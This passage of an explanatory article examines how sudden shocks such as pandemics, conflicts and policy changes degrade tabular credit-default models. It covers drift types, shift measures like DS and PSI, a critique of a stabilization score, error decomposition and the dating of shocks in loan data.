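# Sudden external shocks and the failure of tabular predictive models

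## What is a sudden shock, and how does it differ from gradual drift?

A tabular predictive model estimates an unknown outcome from a table in which each row is a case and each column is a recorded feature. Banks use such models to decide on loans, hospitals to flag patients at risk, and retailers to forecast sales. Analysts build the model from past rows with known outcomes and then apply it to new rows, assuming that the new rows resemble the old. A shock is a sudden event outside the model that changes the data at once, so that one can compare the data before and after it. A pandemic, an armed conflict or a change of policy can end the resemblance between new and old rows within days. Slower changes, which researchers call gradual drift, reduce it over months or years.

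### A lender's default model

A lender that wants to predict which applicants will default, or fail to repay as their contract requires, first needs a rule for what counts as default, such as falling 90 days behind within a year of signing. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a real table of 1,347,681 loans from June 2007 to December 2018, with ten features per loan, including the borrower's debt relative to income, credit score, length of employment and home ownership. Just under 20% of the loans ended in default. The initial training data are the loans from before 2010, and the tests use each later year in turn. Researchers call this an out-of-time split, and it matches the lender's situation, since a lender must learn from past borrowers and lend to new ones.

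The model gives each applicant a probability of default. The AUC measures how well it ranks applicants, as the chance that it ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: of 1,000 applicants rated at 5%, about 50 should default. A lender needs the ranking to decide whom to refuse and the probabilities to set interest rates and reserves. A model can lose its calibration and still rank applicants equally well. If a fault halved every predicted probability, the order of applicants, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same, but the lender would set aside half the money it needs.

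### What can change in the data

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) expresses this formally as a difference between the joint distribution P(X, Y) at one time and at another, where X is the features of a case and Y is its outcome. In a model of loan defaults, P(X) describes how common each kind of applicant is, P(Y) is the overall share of defaulters, and P(Y|X) is the chance of default for an applicant with given features, which the model estimates. Since P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X), any shift must involve a change in the mix of applicants, in the relationship between features and outcome, or in both.

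Covariate shift is a change only in the mix of inputs a model receives. Suppose a lender starts advertising at universities. Applicants with short job histories become more common, but applicants with the same recorded data are as risky as before. The relationship between that data and risk still holds, though the model may have learned it badly for these applicants if the training data included few of them.

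Under label shift, the share of defaulters changes, but the profiles of defaulters and payers stay the same. If a downturn raises the default rate from 5% to 10% in this way, Bayes' rule implies that every applicant's odds of default rise by the same factor, (10/90) ÷ (5/95), or about 2.1. Someone whom the model rates at 10% now has a risk of about 19%. The AUC stays the same because the ranking of applicants and the profiles of both groups are unchanged, but the model is no longer calibrated because it underestimates every applicant's risk. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) proves a corresponding result for yes-or-no decisions. The shares of defaulters and of payers that a model classifies correctly do not depend on P(Y), but the share of flagged applicants who go on to default does.

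Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same row carries a different risk. If a government orders restaurants to close, a waiter with five years in the job, a good credit score and little debt has the same data as a month earlier but is far more likely to default. The downturn above is also a concept shift by this definition, though a simple and uniform one, so the categories overlap. Much of the literature calls concept shift "real drift" and covariate shift "virtual drift", and uses "concept drift" for all of these shifts.

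Tables may be especially prone to concept shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables and hidden confounders. People continue to agree about what a photograph shows, but whether a borrower repays a loan can depend on something the table doesn't record, such as whether the borrower's employer is about to close.

Real episodes often combine a changed mix of cases with a changed link between features and outcomes, which Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, call mixed drift. One change can then hide the other. *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers* (2025) compares loans from 2006 and 2010, before and after the financial crisis. Among borrowers with a FICO score (the standard US credit score) below 706, the default rate fell from 6.36% to 2.77%. Lenders had tightened their standards,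 and the low-score borrowers they still accepted were stronger in other respects. Given those stronger features, a model built on pre-crisis lending predicted a default rate of 2.4%, about 0.4 percentage points below the actual rate. The paper attributes this small gap to a worse economy, which had raised the risk of any given borrower in the group even though the group's overall default rate fell.

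Validators of credit models can turn the same division into a procedure. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) first tests whether a changed mix of applicants explains a fall in a model's performance, then attributes whatever is left to the model itself, as concept shift. Anything the earlier steps miss is therefore also counted as concept shift.

### Fast and slow change

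None of this involves speed. The usual classification by speed goes back to reviews such as Alexey Tsymbal's *The Problem of Concept Drift* (2004), whose example of a sudden change was a student who graduates and all at once has quite different money concerns. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, set out four patterns that are still in use:

- In sudden drift one state replaces another at once, as when a technician swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration. A legal cap on interest rates that takes effect on a fixed date would do the same to a loan table.
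- Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states. The sensor slowly wears out; inflation slowly eats into borrowers' wages.
- In gradual drift, in their narrow sense, the old state and the new one alternate for a while until the new one takes over. A lender would see this if its branches moved one by one to a new kind of loan.
- Recurring drift brings back an earlier state, such as the borrowing season before Christmas.

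Gama and colleagues do not count a single odd case, or outlier, as drift. Khan and Sadaoui give the COVID-19 pandemic and new market regulations as examples of sudden drift. They also note that some researchers treat incremental drift as a variant of gradual drift. Grouping the two is enough for a contrast with sudden shocks, so "gradual drift" here covers any shift that builds up over a long period.

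These labels leave open how fast a change must be to count as sudden. Webb and colleagues define drift in terms of a distance D between the distributions at two times, without requiring a particular formula for D. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between its start and its end, and its duration is the time between them. Path length is the total distance the distribution moves during the drift. For example, a distribution that moves out to a distance of 0.5 and then straight back to 0.3 has a magnitude of 0.3 and a path length of 0.7. Path length divided by duration gives the average rate. A drift is abrupt if its duration is at or below some limit δ, and major if its magnitude reaches some threshold γ. They give a market crash as an example of abrupt drift and a recession as an example of extended drift.

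The analyst has to choose δ and γ, which Webb and colleagues acknowledge makes the categories subjective. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, avoid the choice by giving abrupt drift a width of exactly zero. That works for artificial data, but it would exclude a lockdown that took two weeks to reach a loan book. Webb's definition, with a δ of one month, would count that lockdown as abrupt, which seems more useful. Webb and colleagues also note that their classification assumes stable periods before and after each drift, an assumption they call questionable for many data streams. This matters for shocks because the months afterwards may not be stable.

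### Speed, size, permanence and cause

A shock can be small and a drift large, because the duration of a change is separate from its magnitude. A regulator that lowers the maximum loan from 10,000 to 9,500 euros changes the data overnight, but only slightly. Ten years of rising house prices can leave a lender with borrowers who resemble hardly anyone in the original data, even if no single month looked unusual.

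The size of a drift has two parts. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes severity, which is how far the distribution has moved, from zone of influence, which is whether the drift affects the whole range of cases or only a limited region. The restaurant closure may multiply the risk for 3% of borrowers and leave the rest unchanged, so its effect looks minor when averaged over the table.

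Webb and colleagues tested how the size of an abrupt change affects learning algorithms. They generated artificial data streams with five features, made one such change in each, and let a range of algorithms keep training throughout. When the link from features to outcome changed, a larger change always caused a larger immediate jump in error, but several algorithms took equally long to recover from large and small changes. Error also jumped after covariate shifts, even though the right answer for every row stayed the same. Some tree-based learners even ended up more accurate after a big covariate shift, apparently because it made rare combinations of features common enough to learn. Webb and colleagues call these results preliminary. If nobody retrains a credit model, its error would still jump after such a change, but it could not recover by learning from new data.

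A shock can also reverse itself. Webb and colleagues use "blip" for a state that very briefly replaces the normal one, such as the Cyber Monday sales. They point out that a system that adapts to a blip may lose accuracy afterwards if it fails to restore the old model. A lender would face this risk if a payment system broke down for ten days and thousands of sound borrowers missed an instalment. On day three, the lender might be unable to tell whether the change was a blip or would last.

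The cause of drift is separate from its speed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) models the data as a system of equations for how each variable arises from the others. It classifies drift by which part of the system has changed, and treats rate and recurrence as further properties. This is useful in practice because changes that look equally sudden can need different remedies. A war and a new application form that records monthly instead of yearly income can both produce a jump on a single day, but the lender can fix only the form problem in its own software.

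### Why a sliding window follows a drift and lags a jump

A common response to change is to retrain the model periodically on a sliding window, which contains only the most recent data. Suppose the default risk for one kind of applicant rises from 5% to 11%. In one scenario it climbs by 0.1 percentage points a month for five years, and in the other it jumps in a single month. The lender estimates the risk as an average over the latest twelve months, and we assume for now that it learns outcomes immediately.

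| Months since the change began | Slow climb: true risk | Slow climb: estimate | Jump: true risk | Jump: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 5.01% | 11% | 5.50% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 5.05% | 11% | 6.50% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 5.18% | 11% | 8.00% |
| 12 | 6.2% | 5.65% | 11% | 11.00% |
| 60 | 11.0% | 10.45% | 11% | 11.00% |

The two changes are equally large. During the slow climb, the estimate trails by at most about half a point. After the jump, it starts five and a half points too low, and six months later half of the window still predates the jump. A real model does more than average, but it learns from the same mix of old and new rows. Prati and de Faria derive the general pattern for averaged performance measures: after an abrupt change, a window of n steps takes exactly n steps to discard the old state, while an average that gradually discounts old cases trails a steady change by a constant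 lag.

A three-month window would drop all data from before the jump within three months, but it would hold only a quarter as many cases as a twelve-month window. With 1,000 new loans a month and a default rate of 5%, the lender would be learning from about 150 defaults instead of 600. This loss of data is why Gama and colleagues warn that short windows do worse in stable periods. They add that windowing may also fail under slow change if the change outlasts the window. The table shows a mild case of this, in which the half-point error lasts as long as the climb.

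Real lenders also face label delay, the wait before a loan can be counted as good or bad. If that wait is twelve months, the window reaches back a further year. During the slow climb, the estimate is then 1.75 points too low. After the jump, it stays at 5%, six points too low, for a full year before the first new outcome enters the window, and the old outcomes take most of a second year to clear.

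Some methods try to anticipate drift by extrapolating it. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained a model on synthetic tables whose causal relationships shift gradually over time, so that it learns to continue a trend. Across 18 datasets, it reached an AUC of 0.832, compared with 0.786 for the strongest competitors. This is a large gain, but the method assumes gradual change, and a sudden jump has no earlier trend to extrapolate.

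### Two meanings of "sudden drift"

Definitions of sudden drift differ on what has to change, sometimes within one paper. *Mitigating Model Drift in Developing Economies using Synthetic Data and Outliers* (Varshavskiy, Boboeva et al., 2025) studies credit data from Central Asia, Azerbaijan and Jordan. Its review of earlier work describes sudden drift as an abrupt change in the relation between inputs and outputs, caused by pandemics, conflicts or policy changes. But its own formal definition of a shock considers only the features. An event is a shock if the distance between each feature's distributions before and after the event, averaged across features, reaches a chosen threshold.

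These definitions classify different events as shocks. The university advertising campaign, if it starts on one day and draws enough students, is a shock by the feature definition, but the model may remain accurate. The restaurant closure may not show up in the features at all, because last year's income, the credit score and the years in the job have not changed, yet the model is now badly wrong about waiters. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that one can detect a change in P(X) without knowing any outcomes, while detecting a change in P(Y|X) typically requires labelled cases. A lender can therefore measure a change in P(X) within days of a shock but may have to wait a year to measure a change in P(Y|X). In the meantime, a small change in the features is not evidence that their relationship to default has stayed the same.

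## How is the size of a shock measured against a pre-shock baseline?

A lender receives features long before outcomes, so the quickest way to measure the size of a shock is to compare a table of features from before the event with one from after it. The earlier records, together with the model's performance on them, are the pre-shock baseline. Varshavskiy and colleagues use this comparison in their feature-based definition of a shock. The event must be sudden and isolated, and the averaged distance between the two tables, which they call the Distribution Shift score (DS), must reach a threshold τ. They ignore how the data changed between the two states.

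### The Distribution Shift score

DS is an average of distances, one for each feature. For a categorical feature, such as home ownership, the distance is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each category's share. For example, if 50% of applicants had a mortgage, 40% rented and 10% owned their home outright before a shock, and the shares afterwards are 42%, 50% and 8%, the changes are 8, 10 and 2 percentage points. They add up to 20 points, so the distance is 0.10. This means that moving 10% of the old applicants into another category would reproduce the new shares.

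For a numeric variable such as income, the distance is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. At each income level, the share of applicants who earn that much or less may differ before and after the shock, and the KS statistic is the largest such difference. If 30% of applicants earned at most 1,000 euros a month before the shock and 45% do after it, and the gap is smaller at every other income, the statistic is 0.15.

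Both distances run from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that do not overlap. If the lowest exchange rate after a shock is above the highest one before it, the KS statistic is therefore 1 whether the currency lost a tenth of its value or half.

The score is then:

DS = (sum of total variation distances + sum of KS statistics) ÷ number of features

If the applicants' ages also shifted by 0.05, DS across the three features is (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05) ÷ 3 = 0.10. If the lender's table has seven more features, none of which changed, DS falls to 0.30 ÷ 10 = 0.03. With a τ of 0.05, the same event and applicants therefore produce a shock in the three-feature table but not in the ten-feature table.

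Duplicate and irrelevant columns also distort the score. The US loan table that Varshavskiy and colleagues use has separate columns for the upper and lower ends of each borrower's credit-score range. The two move together, so any change in credit scores counts twice. Their table from Kazakhstan has a column that evidently contains mobile phone numbers, and it carries as much weight in the average as income.

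Varshavskiy and colleagues call τ "fixed, domain-informed" but never give it a value. The formula has no time variable, so only the verbal part of the definition requires a shock to be sudden.

### Six lending datasets

Varshavskiy and colleagues calculate DS for private loan data from five countries and for public data from Lending Club, a US lending platform. They split four of the datasets at the date of a conflict and the other two at random.

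| Loans from | Split | DS |
|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | Date of a trade conflict | 0.2250 |
| Azerbaijan | Date of an armed conflict | 0.1802 |
| Kazakhstan | Date of an armed conflict | 0.1212 |
| Lending Club | Date of a trade conflict | 0.1193 |
| Uzbekistan | Random | 0.0050 |
| Jordan | Random | 0.0026 |

Any τ between 0.006 and 0.119 would classify all four conflicts as shocks and neither random split as one, so these datasets do little to narrow the choice of τ.

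Varshavskiy and colleagues take the low scores of the random splits to be what data without a shock would produce. This is a weak control because a random split puts loans from every month into both halves, which removes the effect of the shock along with every other effect of time, such as inflation, new loan products and a growing customer base. A split at any date keeps those other effects. No dataset has a DS for both kinds of split, so one cannot tell how much of the 0.12 to 0.23 came from the conflicts. A better control would split the same loans at a quiet date, with equally long periods on either side, and measure how much higher DS is at the conflict.

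The choice of features further increases the contrast. Six of the 19 features in the Tajik table describe the economy rather than the borrower: two versions of the dollar exchange rate, monthly remittances, and the prices of aluminium, oil and cotton. Borrowers who apply at the same time share these values, so a split by date can give these features distances close to 1 even if the borrowers have not changed. If each of the six had a distance of 0.7 and the other thirteen had a distance of 0, DS would be 0.22, almost exactly the reported figure. The Uzbek table also contains economic series, but a random split spreads every month over both halves, so these series add almost nothing to DS.

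Kazakhstan's table reaches 0.12 without any economic series, so economic series cannot be the whole explanation. Its categorical variables include the application date. No date falls on both sides of a split by date, so that column alone would add about 0.045 if the calculation included it.

Chance also adds a little to the measured shift, because two random samples from the same population always differ somewhat, and smaller samples tend to differ more. Even with no shift, the KS statistic for a continuous feature and an even split would average about 0.03 for Azerbaijan's roughly 2,700 loans and 0.003 for Tajikistan's 347,000. The 0.03 is small compared with Azerbaijan's measured 0.18, but chance differences would matter to a lender computing DS from a few hundred applications a week after an event.

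### The population stability index

Banks have an older measure, the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe as something of an industry standard. It first divides a feature into groups, such as income bands. If q is a group's share in the baseline and p is its share now, then:

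PSI = sum over all groups of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, a PSI from 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The change in home ownership above has a PSI of 0.041, which a bank would ignore, and a total variation distance of 0.10. If every share had moved twice as far, the distance would double to 0.20 and the PSI would quadruple to 0.16. Because the two measures scale differently, the PSI thresholds that banks use cannot serve as τ.

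PSI is also far more sensitive than the total variation distance to changes in small groups. A group that grows from 0.1% to 5% of applicants contributes 0.19 to the PSI by itself, although the total variation distance is only 0.049. If a group is empty in one of the two periods, PSI is infinite. This is a particular problem for shocks, because an emergency loan scheme can create a new category. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) contrasts PSI with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that cannot exceed ln 2 but reacts less to shifts. The total variation distance in DS also has an upper limit and is easy to explain. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend its complement, the overlap, for that reason. An overlap of 0.8 means that 80% of the two distributions coincide.

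PSI gives some idea of how far features move in ordinary years. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) compared Lending Club loans from 2007–2016 with loans from 2017 and found a PSI of 0.097 for the share of available revolving credit in use and 0.074 for the interest rate. In 2018 the values were 0.331 and 0.153, although most of that year falls after the trade conflict that Varshavskiy and colleagues used as the dividing point for the same lender's loans. By the rule of thumb, credit use had changed substantially by 2018, but the model's AUC barely changed, from 0.709 in 2017 to 0.711 in 2018.

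Tiwari's figures also show that an average can hide shifts in individual features. Ten of the twelve features listed stayed below 0.1 in 2018. Averaging all twelve, as DS does with its distances, gives 0.07, which would count as no substantial change.

A statistical test can help judge whether a change is due to chance, but someone still has to decide how large a change matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a test that draws many artificial samples from the baseline shares, calculates the PSI of each, and measures how often chance alone produces a value as high as the real one. With large samples, such tests flag almost any change as significant. In their example, a bank scores 100,000 customers, and the share of men has risen from 50% to 50.5%. A KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the change is almost certainly real, but few lenders would care about it.

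### Changes that leave the score low

DS is calculated for each feature separately, so it misses changes in how features go together. If applicants' incomes and requested loan amounts are distributed as before, but the large loans now go to low earners, every distance is zero even though the loans are much riskier. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) tested such a case with artificial data in *Explanation Shift*. They drew 50,000 rows from each of two populations. Each of two features had the same distribution in both populations, but the correlation between the features was 0 in one and 0.2 in the other. KS tests on the individual features showed no difference, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. The outcome was the product of the two features plus noise, so its average rose from 0 to 0.2. The researchers did find the change when they compared how much each feature contributed to the model's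 predictions.

Concept shift, as in the restaurant closure, can also leave DS at zero. In the extreme case of loans already on the books, the lender recorded the features at application, so they stay the same however many borrowers later lose their jobs. Du Pisanie and colleagues similarly note that scorecards for collecting overdue debts may look stable while inflation or higher interest rates are already reducing customers' ability to pay.

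The score can also be high when little important has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. When a new lender checks everyone's credit file for marketing, every customer gains an enquiry and the distribution shifts sharply, but nobody has become less likely to repay. Mougan and colleagues point out that a shift in a feature the model hardly uses sets off an alarm without changing any prediction.

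Studies of deployed and industrial models support this caution. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) tracked six features and the predictions of forecasting models, and found no association between drift, including drift in KS distance, and changes in performance. However, the models performed well throughout, so there were few failures to predict. *TabReD* (2024), a collection of tabular datasets from industry, includes a loan-default dataset on which performance appears to improve as the data move away from the training period, possibly because outcomes became less noisy and so easier to predict. A model trained on the newer data would have performed even better.

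One remedy is to measure the shift in the model's output. Banks can calculate a PSI for the model's predicted risk groups, so features the model doesn't use have no effect. But two changes can cancel out, as du Pisanie and colleagues note for the average predicted risk, for instance when applicants have lower incomes but longer credit histories. In *SHAPSHIFT*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) divide a change in a model's average prediction among changes in the mix of cases. In one medical dataset, the average predicted rate of malignancy fell by 25 percentage points between early and later cases, and a single change in the mix of tumours accounted for most of the fall. This method explains why the predictions moved, but it doesn't test whether the new predictions are right.

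### The Stabilization Score

Varshavskiy and colleagues also want to judge how well a model withstands a shock, because they use the answer to test whether artificial extreme cases in the training data make models steadier. A loss of performance seems more excusable after a large shock than after a small one, so their Stabilization Score divides the change in AUC by a term that grows with DS:

Score = 1 − |AUC before − AUC after| ÷ (1 + ln(1 + DS + 0.00001))

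The tiny constant is there for numerical stability. If an AUC is below 0.5, they first replace it with 1 minus its value, which keeps the score between 0.5 and 1. Higher scores are supposed to mean greater stability. The formula gives these results:

| AUC before | AUC after | DS | Stabilization Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.225 | 0.917 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.900 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.225 | 0.917 |
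| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.834 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.917 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 1.000 |

The first two rows use the DS values of Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. One shift is 45 times as large as the other, but the scores differ by less than 0.02. For the same loss, even a DS of 1, where no feature overlaps with its past, would raise the score only to 0.941. The score therefore corrects only slightly for the size of the shock and mostly reflects the change in AUC.

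The third row shows that the score penalises improvements in the same way as losses. Varshavskiy and colleagues describe such improvements in their Lending Club experiments, where some models had a higher AUC after the shock than before it.

The flip at 0.5 also lets a model score better after a larger fall. A model whose AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.50 has become useless and scores 0.834. One that falls to 0.40 scores better, and one that falls to 0.30 scores as perfectly stable. Varshavskiy and colleagues justify the flip by the possibility that somebody has swapped the labels for good and bad loans, in which case a model with an AUC of 0.30 is informative once its ranking is reversed. But a lender in the middle of a shock does not know to reverse the ranking, and until the outcomes arrive it will go on approving the applicants who are most likely to default.

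The score also omits performance level and calibration. A model with an AUC of 0.50 before and after the shock gets a perfect score, and so does a model that keeps its ranking while the true default rate doubles. Reporting both AUC values and a measure of calibration with DS would take slightly more space but avoid all of these problems.

### Splitting a fall in performance by cause

A lender whose model has deteriorated will want to know whether the applicants changed or their risk did. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method called DISDE that divides the rise in a model's average error between the two. The difficulty is that one can only compare old and new risk for kinds of applicants that appear in both periods. DISDE therefore constructs a shared population S, which gives most weight to applicants who are common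 both before and after. Write R_old(x) for the model's average error on applicants with features x before the shock, R_new(x) for the same after it, and E for an average over a population. Then:

E_new[R_new] − E_old[R_old] = (E_S[R_old] − E_old[R_old]) + E_S[R_new − R_old] + (E_new[R_new] − E_S[R_new])

Suppose the error rate rose from 20% before the shock to 32% after it. Among the kinds of applicants found in both the old and new data, it would have been 22% with the old outcomes and is 29% with the new ones. Of the 12-point rise, 2 points come from a greater share of familiar but difficult applicants, 7 from a changed link between features and outcome, and 3 from applicants who were rare or absent in the old data. The first and third parts are covariate shift, which totals 5 points, and the second is concept shift.

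Nobody can sample from S directly, so Cai and colleagues approximate it with weights, using a second model trained to tell old rows from new ones. With equal numbers of both, each old row gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that it is new, and each new row gets a weight proportional to the estimated probability that it is old. Rows that the second model cannot confidently classify count most. Because this model uses whole rows, it can also detect changes in correlations that DS misses.

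Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on census data where they knew why accuracy fell. A model that predicted employment was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% in Maryland. They had left education out of the data, and people in Maryland are more educated. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the drop to a change in the link between features and outcome, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under. DISDE attributed most of its errors in the general population to unfamiliar cases, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too many young ones, reweighting the existing rows was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

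Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied DISDE more widely in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They found 169 pairs of tabular datasets in which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy when moved from one dataset to the other. In 87% of the pairs, a changed link between features and outcome accounted for more than half of the loss. If shocks behave the same way, DS leaves out the main cause of most failures. However, Liu and colleagues mostly compared places, such as California and Puerto Rico. In their featured comparison across time, of US public health coverage in 2010 and 2017, accuracy fell by 6.4 points and the changed link explained only 13% of the fall. That comparison spans seven years rather than a sudden shock, so the evidence on shocks themselves is limited.

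The method can also fail after a severe shock, because there may be few shared applicants. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined when old and new features cover different ranges, and proposes a replacement. The Tajik table would have this problem because its exchange rates and commodity prices roughly indicate when each person applied, so the second model could distinguish old rows from new ones almost perfectly. DISDE also works with a subset of the features, so an analyst could leave those columns out of the comparison, but any effect of the exchange rate on default would then appear as concept shift.

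DISDE averages errors over single cases, whereas the AUC compares pairs of cases. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), which develops a related method, leaves the AUC to future work. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* gives credit validators a way to examine a ranking measure. This measure is also called a KS statistic, but it compares the scores of good and bad borrowers within one period, so a higher value is better. The procedure first resamples the loans many times to check that the fall in the statistic is too large to be chance. It then reweights the old borrowers to match the new mix of products, then the new mix of features, and recalculates the statistic each time. If the reweighted old value is close to the current one, the borrowers have become harder to rank and the model's logic may still be sound.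 So far, only simulations support the procedure.

These measures still rely on averages, which dilute the effect of a local shock such as the restaurant closure. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore searches for subgroups with a large performance loss and then looks for the kind of shift that caused it, though the analyst must choose the minimum subgroup size and the minimum loss in advance.

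All of these decompositions need outcomes from after the shock, but fewer than retraining needs. Cai and colleagues designed DISDE for situations with enough new outcomes to evaluate a model but too few to build one. A lender could therefore learn why its model failed before it has the data to replace it.

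## When does a shock begin and end in the data?

To compare data from before and after a shock, an analyst has to choose the date that divides them. The date of the event may not suit a loan table, because the features and outcomes change on other days and the lender learns the outcomes even later.

### Four dates in a loan book

Suppose a government closes shops and restaurants on 16 March 2020, and a lender counts a loan as a default if the borrower falls 90 days behind within 12 months of signing. The features of new applications may change within days, because different people apply, but outcomes take longer to change. Borrowers who were already two months behind may fail to catch up, which adds a few defaults within weeks. But a borrower who was up to date and misses the instalment due on 1 April reaches 90 days only on 30 June. The lender sees that default immediately, but it cannot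 calculate the final default rate for a group of loans until their 12-month windows have closed.

| Loan signed | Features | Part of the outcome window after the closure | Outcome complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2019 | Pre-shock | None | 1 March 2020 |
| 1 October 2019 | Pre-shock | 6.5 of 12 months | 1 October 2020 |
| 1 April 2020 | Post-shock | All 12 months | 1 April 2021 |

An analyst who sorts loans by signing date would put the October loan in the pre-shock baseline, although more than half of its outcome window falls after the closure. Every loan signed in the year before the closure has an outcome window that runs past it, so a clean baseline has to stop in mid-March 2019. If the analyst trains a model on all loans signed before the closure, using the outcomes known today, the training data includes some pandemic defaults. A test on later loans may then understate how badly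 the lender's real model did, since nobody had those outcomes in March 2020.

Label delay also means that the newest usable loans are a year old when a model is deployed. Amed, Chan and Banerjee (2025), in *PDx*, point out that lenders then typically leave the model unchanged for nearly a year, by which time those loans are almost two years old. Their tests leave a gap between the loans used to choose a model and the loans it scores, to give the earlier outcomes time to mature. Most studies of learning from data streams, however, assume that outcomes arrive immediately, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024).

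Early outcomes can also mislead. By October 2020, the lender knows which of its April loans have already defaulted, but it can't yet confirm that any of the others is good. If it counts only settled cases, every April loan it counts is a default. If it counts all the others as good, it underestimates the risk. According to Prati and de Faria, a delay unrelated to the outcome or the model only makes the measured performance out of date, but a delay that depends on either one biases the measurement. In lending it depends on both, because defaults become known before full repayments and rejected applicants never produce an outcome.

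The lender can reduce the bias by comparing loans at the same age, for example the share of April 2020 loans in default after six months with the share for April 2019 loans. It can also choose an outcome that can be observed sooner. For example, a dataset of Indian two-wheeler loans used by Amed and colleagues counts borrowers who fall 30 days behind within three months. This outcome is known nine months sooner, but it is milder than default because some of those borrowers will catch up.

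### Do the published dates match the events?

Varshavskiy and colleagues use two dates for their four conflict splits. They split the Tajik and Lending Club loans at 22 March 2018 for the "trade conflict", and the Kazakh and Azerbaijani loans at 30 December 2021 for the "armed conflict". They don't name the conflicts or explain the dates.

The first date, 22 March, matches a step in the trade dispute between the United States and China. The US Trade Representative's *Section 301 Fact Sheet* describes a memorandum that President Trump signed that day. The memorandum gave officials 15 days to publish a list of Chinese products for proposed tariffs, with public comments and a hearing to follow. No tariff under this procedure took effect on 22 March. A Tajik borrower would have felt the dispute only indirectly, perhaps through metal prices or the exchange rate, and there is no obvious reason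 why this would have happened on the same day as for a borrower in California.

The second date is harder to explain. PBS NewsHour's *Biden, Putin talk nearly an hour about Russian troop buildup near Ukraine* (2021) reports that the two presidents spoke by telephone on 30 December 2021. More than six weeks later, DW's *Biden vows decisive response if Russia attacks Ukraine* (2022) still described an invasion only as a threat. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, eight weeks after the call. Kazakhstan had violent unrest from 2 January 2022, which fits the date better but would not explain why Azerbaijan has the same date. The split may simply have been placed near the end of the year for convenience.

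If the invasion was the intended shock, the first eight weeks of "post-shock" loans came before it. If those loans made up 15% of the later group and resembled the baseline, every distance in the DS formula would be 15% too small, so a true distance of 0.20 would appear as 0.17.

Later events in the post-shock period may matter more. The lowest oil price in the Tajik table is 21.04 dollars a barrel. Monthly average prices have fallen that low only once in the past two decades, in April 2020, so the loans after the March 2018 split almost certainly include some from the pandemic, which may account for part of Tajikistan's DS. In the Azerbaijani table, which seems to cover about two years, inflation ranges from 3.3% to 13.9% and may account for part of Azerbaijan's DS.

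The outcomes also overlap the split. At least three quarters of the Tajik loans ran for 12 months or longer, so many borrowers who signed in the year before 22 March 2018 were still repaying on that date.

### Leaving out a buffer

People often react to an event before it happens. If a government announces in January that it will cap interest rates in July, lenders may hurry to sign high-interest loans in the spring, and some borrowers may wait for the cap. Spring lending then doesn't represent normal conditions well. Researchers who study dated events commonly end the baseline early, leaving out a buffer of data just before the event.

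The first public sign of the event is a reasonable guide to the buffer's length. The trade memorandum's official text, in the Federal Register's *Actions by the United States Related to the Section 301 Investigation* (2018), refers to a presidential order of 14 August 2017 to decide whether to investigate China. The investigation opened four days later, and USTR held a public hearing that October. A buffer starting in mid-August would remove seven months of loans. For a pandemic lockdown, a few weeks may be enough.

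A longer buffer leaves fewer loans and makes the baseline older, so more of the gradual drift enters the comparison. An analyst can check the buffer's length by measuring how far each week's applications are from a fixed early baseline. If that distance starts to climb before the buffer begins, the buffer is too short.

This buffer deals with changes in behaviour and does not replace the maturity gap in Amed and colleagues' tests. With a 12-month default window, the lender still has to leave out loans made in the year before the shock, even if nobody anticipated it, because their outcome windows include months from both before and after it.

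### Finding the date in the data

Instead of taking the date from the news, an analyst can look for a structural break, a point at which the parameters of a statistical model change. The oldest common method, the Chow test, checks one date chosen in advance. It fits a single model to all the data, then separate models before and after the date, and asks whether the separate models fit much better:

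F = ((SSE₀ − SSE₁) ÷ k) ÷ (SSE₁ ÷ (n − m))

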